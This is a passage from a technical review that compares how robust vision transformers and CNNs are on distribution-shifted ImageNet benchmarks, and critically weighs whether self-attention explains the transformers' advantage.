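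| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | MixUp, CutMix | 77.1% | 6.1% | 55.1 | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | All three | 76.4% | 5.5% | 54.0 | 9.1% |
| ResNet-50-Best | SGD, cosine | RandAug, MixUp | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50\* | AdamW, cosine | All three | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| DeiT-S | AdamW, cosine | All three | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Augmentation mattered most, the schedule made little difference, and AdamW made the CNN worse with or without augmentation. Adding CutMix to RandAug and MixUp worsened all three scores, although CutMix had helped a lot against textured patches.

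ResNet-50-Best closed about 34% of the original gap on ImageNet-A (3.1 of 9.0 points), 57% on ImageNet-C (5.6 of 9.9) and 53% on Stylized-ImageNet (2.5 of 4.7). In their introduction, Bai and colleagues write that changes to training have only "subtle effects" on these tests. That is a fair description of the cosine schedule, but the full recipe closed more than half the gap on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, the two test sets without a selection problem. They also make the improvement look smaller by measuring it from the ResNet-50 with the cosine schedule, which already scored slightly better than the original.

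DeiT-S still led the CNN by 5.9 points on ImageNet-A, 4.3 on ImageNet-C and 2.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. Since Bai and colleagues had searched for the CNN's best training recipe on these same test sets, this is good evidence that something other than the recipe helps DeiT-S. The cause may not be self-attention, because the two networks also differ in their first layers, normalization and activation function. Bai and colleagues do not report testing the GELU activation function on these images, although switching the CNN to GELU closed the gap against pixel attacks.

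Bai et al. also report no out-of-distribution test of DeiT-S with weaker augmentation, so their results do not show how much of its robustness comes from training. Much of it may, since *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) found that vision transformers depend heavily on augmentation techniques such as MixUp and CutMix.

### Smaller and larger models

Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeiT-Mini, a transformer with about 10 million parameters, and with smaller and larger ResNets.

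| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18-Best | 11.7 million | 66.8% | 2.0% | 62.7 | 9.5% |
| DeiT-Mini | 10.0 million | 72.9% | 8.2% | 54.7 | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50-Best | 25.6 million | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 22.1 million | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-101\* | 44.6 million | 78.0% | 8.8% | 49.2 | 11.6% |
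| ResNet-101-Best | 44.6 million | 77.8% | 11.5% | 47.4 | 13.3% |

DeiT-Mini beat ResNet-18-Best on all three test sets, but it was also six percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. A model that recognizes objects better should also do better on difficult images, so this comparison provides little evidence about robustness and even less about the effect of self-attention.

The comparisons with larger CNNs depend on the training recipe. Bai and colleagues stress that DeiT-S beat ResNet-101\*, which is twice its size, on every test set. But ResNet-101-Best was slightly ahead of DeiT-S on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and slightly behind on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50-Best beat DeiT-Mini on everything except ImageNet-A. So except on ImageNet-A, a well-trained CNN about twice the transformer's size does at least as well. The transformer is still more robust per parameter, though Pinto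 and colleagues doubt that parameter counts measure capacity well.

The differences between DeiT-S and ResNet-101-Best are all below one point, too small to rank the models. Bai and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so readers cannot tell how much a network's scores would change if it were retrained from a different random start.

### Distillation in both directions

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the answers of a teacher model. If the teacher gives category $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, training makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

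$$\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

as small as possible. The student therefore learns which wrong answers the teacher finds plausible as well as which answer it prefers. Bai and colleagues used this to test whether ResNet-50 could learn robustness from DeiT-S, and then swapped the roles.

| Student | Teacher | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
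| ResNet-50\* | None | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50\* | DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | None | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| DeiT-S | ResNet-50\* | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |

Each student scored much closer to its own architecture's usual level than to its teacher's. Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's robustness comes from its design and "cannot be transferred" to a ResNet. But a little did transfer. Learning from DeiT-S closed 9% of the gap between ResNet-50\* and DeiT-S on ImageNet-A, 18% on ImageNet-C and a third on Stylized-ImageNet.

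The ResNet-50 student was also at a disadvantage, because Bai and colleagues trained it with DeiT's recipe, which they had already found to work poorly for this network. ResNet-50-Best, trained without a teacher, did better than the student on all three test sets.

The result holds without ImageNet-A and favours an explanation based on architecture. A student network is trained to match its teacher's outputs only on the training images, and many different ways of processing an image can produce similar outputs there. Its behaviour on unfamiliar images therefore depends largely on its own design. But the experiment swaps one whole network for another, so it cannot separate the effect of self-attention from the effects of the other differences between them.

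### A hybrid of the two

Hybrid-DeiT was the closest Bai and colleagues came to a direct test of self-attention. They fed the output of a late stage of ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini and trained the combined model, which has about 21 million parameters, with DeiT's recipe. It beat a ResNet-50 trained the same way by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S. They took this as a sign that self-attention-like architecture is "essential" for better performance on unfamiliar images. They give no ImageNet-C result for the hybrid in the text.

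Their other results weaken this conclusion. Adding the two gains to the scores of ResNet-50\* gives the hybrid about 5.6% on ImageNet-A and 10.7% on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50-Best, which has no self-attention, scored 6.3% and 10.8%. A better training recipe therefore improved ResNet-50's scores at least as much as the transformer blocks did.

DeiT-Mini alone scored 8.2% on ImageNet-A, so attaching it to a ResNet lowered the score even though the combined model had about twice as many parameters. The hybrid may have picked up some of the ResNet weaknesses that ImageNet-A selects for, or DeiT-Mini's patch stem, which the convolutional layers replaced, may have been helping. However, *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* found that overlapping patches and convolutional layers inside the transformer blocks made transformers more resistant to corruption.

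### Longer training at equal accuracy

For their last comparison, Bai and colleagues trained both families for 300 epochs with DeiT's full recipe. This alone raised DeiT-S from 12.2% to 19.2% on ImageNet-A, another sign that training noticeably affects results. DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, 7.5 on ImageNet-C and 5.6 on Stylized-ImageNet. It is fairer to compare DeiT-S with larger ResNets of about the same clean accuracy.

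| Test set | ResNet-101 | DeiT-S | ResNet-200 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.9% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 17.6% | 19.2% | 23.8% | 27.9% |
| ImageNet-C error | 45.8 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11.9% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 17.9% |

DeiT-S's lead on ImageNet-A shrank from 10.4 points to 1.6 when it was compared with ResNet-101. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs, so the choice of images alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. A lead this small does not fit Bai and colleagues' description of DeiT-S as having "much stronger" robustness. Its leads on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, of about three points each, are more convincing. DeiT-B also led ResNet-200, by 2.8 points on ImageNet-C and 4.3 on Stylized-ImageNet. The transformers therefore have an advantage on these two test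 sets at both model sizes, even though the CNNs are slightly more accurate on clean images.

The ResNets might have done better with a training recipe designed for CNNs. At 100 epochs, switching ResNet-101 from DeiT's recipe to the best CNN recipe improved its scores by 2.7 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on ImageNet-C and 1.7 on Stylized-ImageNet. If the same gains carried over to 300 epochs, which the study did not test, ResNet-101 would overtake DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and trail it by only 1.2 points on ImageNet-C and 1.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. With the same gains, ResNet-200 would still trail DeiT-B on all three.

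These runs make it unlikely that DeiT does better on unfamiliar images only because it is more accurate overall. They do not show which part of its design helps. *Can CNNs Be More Robust than Transformers?* later took up that question by building features of transformers into CNNs.

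## Whether self-attention explains the advantage

Bai and colleagues inferred by elimination that self-attention explains the advantage, after neither a new training recipe nor distillation had closed the gap on unfamiliar images. But DeiT-S also differs from a ResNet in other ways. It has a patch stem, a wide view of the image from the first layer, and fewer activation and normalization layers per block (normalization layers rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep training stable). Any of these differences could explain the advantage.

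Bai and Xie later tested whether self-attention explains the advantage. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust than Transformers?* (2023), they worked with Zeyu Wang and Yuyin Zhou to build parts of the transformer's design into CNNs, leaving out self-attention. They write that they now "stand on the opposite side" from the 2021 paper.

### A CNN with transformer parts

Zeyu Wang and colleagues started from four variants of ResNet that use depth-wise convolution, in which each filter reads one channel of the feature map instead of all of them. This requires much less computation, so they could widen the networks and still match DeiT-S's computation per image. They trained every model with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe. Clean accuracy was also about equal, at 79.6% to 80.0% for the four CNNs and 79.8% for DeiT-S.

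They used Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-C again and added ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They describe the four starting networks as still much less robust than DeiT-S, but this is true on only two of the four tests. On Stylized-ImageNet the CNNs scored 10.6% to 12.9%, against 16.2% for DeiT-S, and on ImageNet-C their error was 47.7 to 50.1, against 42.8. There was almost no gap on the other two tests. The CNNs scored 41.3% to 42.9% on ImageNet-R, against 41.9% for DeiT-S, and 29.1% to 30.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, against 29.1%.

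They then made three changes:

- **Patch stem.** An ordinary ResNet begins with overlapping filters and a pooling step, which together shrink the image fourfold. They replaced both with the 16-by-16-pixel patches that DeiT-S uses.
- **Larger kernels.** They enlarged the depth-wise filters from 3 by 3 to 11 by 11 positions, or 7 by 7 in one network that trained unstably with the larger size.
- **Fewer layers.** A ResNet block has three convolutions, each followed by a normalization layer and a ReLU. They kept only one of each per block.

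The simplest of the four networks, ResNet-DW, shows what each change contributes.

| Model | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-DW | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| with fewer layers | 79.4% | 11.6% | 49.3 | 43.3% | 29.9% |
| with patch stem | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 44.8% | 32.0% |
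| with large kernels and fewer layers | 80.4% | 13.3% | 45.2 | 43.9% | 30.8% |
| with patch stem and fewer layers | 78.7% | 16.2% | 43.0 | 46.3% | 33.1% |
| with patch stem and large kernels | 79.0% | 18.8% | 42.5 | 45.2% | 32.4% |
| with all three | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |

With all three changes, ResNet-DW rose from 10.6% to 18.6% on Stylized-ImageNet and its ImageNet-C error fell from 50.1 to 42.3, so it passed DeiT-S on both. The other three networks did too, and all four beat DeiT-S by wider margins on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ResNet-DW's half-point lead on ImageNet-C is too small to be conclusive, because its error over three training runs averaged 41.7 with a standard deviation of 0.6. There is no such figure for DeiT-S, but with the same recipe it scored 15.1% on Stylized-ImageNet in the 2021 study and 16.2% in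 this one.

The patch stem accounted for most of the improvement. Across the four networks it raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet by 4.1 to 6.4 points and cut ImageNet-C error by 4.0 to 5.8, while lowering clean accuracy by one or two points. Patches of 4 pixels barely helped, and in three of the four networks they made ImageNet-C error worse, so the benefit does not come simply from cutting the image into non-overlapping patches.

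In an appendix experiment, Zeyu Wang and colleagues replaced the patches with a convolutional stem of four overlapping layers. Each layer halves the image, so the stem shrinks it sixteenfold, as the patches do. The stem did almost as well as the patches on Stylized-ImageNet, scoring 16.2% to 16.9%, but it did worse on ImageNet-C, with errors of 46.2 to 49.0 against 42.9 to 44.3 with patches. This suggests that shrinking the image early helps with altered textures, while separate patches help with corruption.

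The best stem also depends on the test and the network. A convolutional stem helped against unfamiliar attacks in Singh and colleagues' tests, and *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* found that overlapping patches helped transformers against corruption.

Larger kernels generally helped, though the gains levelled off. The case for removing layers is weaker. Removing them made little difference to ResNet-DW once the other two changes were in place, and one of the other networks did better on all four test sets when it kept them. The position of the remaining activation also matters a lot. In ResNet-DW, keeping the second ReLU instead of the third lowered clean accuracy to 73.2%.

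Zeyu Wang and colleagues chose these positions by trying the alternatives on the same test sets but did no such search for DeiT-S, so their results are poor evidence that CNNs are the more robust family. However, to show that self-attention isn't necessary for DeiT-S's level of robustness, they needed only one CNN without it that matches DeiT-S with equal computation and the same training recipe, and they found several.

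### Distillation again, and larger networks

They also repeated the distillation test with DeiT-S as the teacher. Distillation again did almost nothing for the unmodified CNNs, and ResNet-DW slipped from 10.6% to 10.2% on Stylized-ImageNet. The modified CNNs beat DeiT-S on all four test sets, but they had already done so without distillation, which changed their Stylized-ImageNet scores by −0.6 to +1.5 points. So the student's design determines the outcome even among CNNs, and the failure of distillation in 2021 was not evidence that CNNs were less robust because they lacked self-attention.

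At DeiT-B's size, three of the four modified CNNs clearly beat the transformer. They scored 22.1% to 23.1% on Stylized-ImageNet against its 19.6%, with ImageNet-C errors of 35.1 to 35.6 against 37.9. The fourth, ResNet-DW, was slightly worse than DeiT-B on both. Zeyu Wang and colleagues used ConvNeXt's training recipe for these runs, so the comparison no longer separates the effect of architecture from that of training. An ordinary ResNet-200 also beat DeiT-B on ImageNet-R (45.1% to 44.7%) and ImageNet-Sketch (34.5% to 32.0%), so the transformer's advantage over plain ResNets does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar image.

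Self-attention also doesn't guarantee robustness. In the same paper, the small transformer Swin-T had an ImageNet-C error of 48.4, about the same as the unmodified CNNs. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN that uses the same amount of computation as Swin-T, had an error of 41.6.

### ConvNeXt against ViT and Swin

Pinto and colleagues compared models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The CNNs included ConvNeXt and the BiT ResNets. The last two columns of the table come from their tests of backgrounds and textures, which are explained below.

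| Model | Type | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Background gap | Texture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Modern CNN | 88 million | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 3.5 | 30.6% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 million | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 4.5 | 27.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 million | 78.0% | 24.2% | 43.2% | 4.3 | 30.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Modern CNN | 196 million | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 3.6 | 35.2% |
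| Swin-L | Transformer | 195 million | 85.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 4.5 | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 million | 84.4% | 47.1% | 61.5% | 4.0 | 47.2% |
| BiT-R152x4 | ResNet | 936 million | 78.2% | 30.8% | 47.6% | 5.8 | 37.2% |

ConvNeXt and Swin are the best-matched pair, and they perform almost equally well. ConvNeXt-B leads Swin-B by about three points on both sets of unfamiliar images and is slightly more accurate on ordinary ones. Among the large models, Swin-L leads by 1.3 points on ImageNet-A and trails by 0.3 on ImageNet-R. The ViT-B/16 result is less informative about architecture because this model was unusually weak. It reached 78.0% on ordinary images, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested a base ViT pre-trained on the same dataset that reached about 84%.

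Pre-training mattered far more than the choice between these two designs. Without ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt-B fell to 35.8% on ImageNet-A and Swin-B to 34.4%.

Three further tests examined whether self-attention keeps a model from relying on superficial clues. For the first, Pinto and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. They fine-tuned each model on these images and then randomized one half. With random photographs, nearly every model stayed above 99% accuracy, and with random digits, they all fell to about 50%, which is chance. ViT-L/16 was a partial exception, at 95.7% and 52.8%. All the models had learned the digit, which was the easier clue, and more or less ignored the photograph.

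The second test put objects on new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a different category rather than the object's own. ConvNeXt depended least on backgrounds. Its accuracy fell by 2.9 to 3.6 points, compared with 4.0 to 4.5 for the transformers. The third test gave each object the texture of another category and counted how often the model still recognized the object. ViT-L/16 did best by a wide margin, but both Swin models did worse than the ConvNeXt of the same size.

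Pinto and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner", including on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The ViTs were the best calibrated on ordinary images, but Swin-L was the best on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues speculated that the gap had closed because of features such as GELU, which ConvNeXt shares with transformers. Their results show that a modern CNN can be as robust as a transformer, but not which part of its design is responsible, because they did not match the training recipes.

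RobustART is a 2021 benchmark of architectures and training techniques by Tang and colleagues. According to Pinto and colleagues, it shows that CNNs do better than transformers on natural changes in the data. That conflicts with the conclusion Bai and colleagues drew the same year, although Yuille co-authored both papers. RobustART appeared before ConvNeXt, so this result does not depend on that modern CNN design.

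### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons that favour transformers use ResNets as their CNNs. Two of them test CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained on 400 million image–text pairs to match images with text. CLIP's ViT and ResNet versions were trained on the same data, so the common objection that the models' training data differed does not apply.

In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues tested these versions in six settings, including driving, medical scans and satellite images. A language model chose corruptions to suit each setting. In five of the six, ViT-B/16 had a lower corruption error than ResNet-101. In manufacturing, the ResNet had the lower error, 0.83 against 0.98 on a scale where CLIP's ViT-L/14 scores 1, and it beat every ViT except one.

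In all six settings, however, the model that was more accurate on clean images also had the lower corruption error. Corruption error counts every mistake on a corrupted image, including those the model would also have made on the clean version. On a second measure, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, ViT-B/16 was ahead in four settings and ResNet-101 in two. Corruption error therefore overstates the transformer's advantage in robustness.

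Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how much edits such as compression, blurring and brightening change CLIP's internal description of an image. They compared two pairs of similarly sized models: ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50, and ViT-L/14 with a ResNet much larger than ResNet-50. The ViT's description changed less in both pairs, for all nine kinds of edit and on all three datasets.

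That is a consistent result, but a model that moves less than another need not make fewer mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that ViT-L/14 moved more than ViT-B/16, yet it had the lower corruption error in five of the six settings that Koddenbrock and colleagues tested. Neither study included a modern CNN such as ConvNeXt, so both support the original finding about ResNets but don't show that self-attention is the reason.

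In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) compared a modern CNN with a modern transformer, though on a very different task. They trained models to find tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue and tested them on new patients. ConvNeXt reached 78.9%, Swin v2 77.3% and ResNet-50 76.4%. The margins of error were 5 to 8.5 points, too large to rank the three models.

### Changing the attention itself

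In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), Ponnock took a more direct approach by manipulating attention inside a transformer. The experiments used small ViTs and ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, but no CNN. Some ViTs started from random parameters and were trained to copy a pre-trained teacher's attention maps, which show what other patches each patch draws on. Others inherited all of the teacher's parameters and were then fine-tuned as usual. A third group was trained from scratch without a teacher.

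The copying worked almost perfectly. The students' attention ended up about 97 times closer to the teacher's than that of the fine-tuned models, which had started as exact copies of the teacher. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on unfamiliar images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones, averaged over four test sets. When training stopped early, the students with copied attention were 1.8 to 5.8 points less robust than the fine-tuned models. After the full 300 epochs, the gap was 0.1 to 1.1 points. The students' attention maps had barely changed in the meantime, so the improvement came from elsewhere in the network.

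Ponnock then added a penalty that pushes different patches to attend to different places. The strongest penalty changed how much the patches differed in where they attend by half the difference between the copied and fine-tuned models. At equal clean accuracy, average robustness changed by less than one point at every penalty strength. With three training runs per strength, the uncertainty ranged from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. The result is evidence against inferring robustness from an attention map. The experiment changed only where the patches attend, so it does not test whether a network with attention is more robust than one without.

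Another result from the same experiments supports the attention explanation. Even when training stopped early, the students with copied attention kept 43.7% to 47.8% of their accuracy on unfamiliar images, while the models trained from scratch kept about 42%. One of these students was less accurate on ordinary images than any model trained from scratch, so higher accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. A good attention pattern therefore seems to help a model learn something useful. The order reversed on artificially corrupted images, though Ponnock tested only one model trained from scratch on them.

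### The remaining case for attention

The best evidence that convolution cannot fully replace attention comes from an appendix to *Can CNNs Be More Robust than Transformers?*. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S scored 19.9% and the four modified CNNs scored 11.8% to 14.0%, although all were trained with the same recipe and had nearly the same clean accuracy. The gap narrowed when the images were enlarged from 224 to 320 pixels, with DeiT-S scoring 23.6% and the CNNs 19.0% to 22.3%. Zeyu Wang and colleagues suggest that higher resolution helps because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than usual.

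ImageNet-A's images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, which may also put networks descended from ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. Even so, a convolutional network can score well. Pinto and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-B trained without ImageNet-21k, and it reached 35.8%, while DeiT-B, a transformer of about the same size, had reached 27.9% in the 2021 study. ConvNeXt-B had a different training recipe and was about two points more accurate on ordinary images, which probably explains some of the difference.

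Second, the modified CNNs may have succeeded by imitating attention. After the patch stem, each position in the feature map is 16 pixels across, so an 11-by-11 kernel spans 176 pixels of the image's 224-pixel width in a single layer. Zeyu Wang and colleagues chose large kernels to mimic self-attention's wide view. If the benefit comes from that wide view, self-attention could still explain much of DeiT-S's robustness, even though a CNN can get the same benefit in another way. Testing this would require replacing the self-attention in DeiT-S with small convolutions while keeping its patches, training recipe and other layers the same. Neither the 2021 study nor its follow-up did this.
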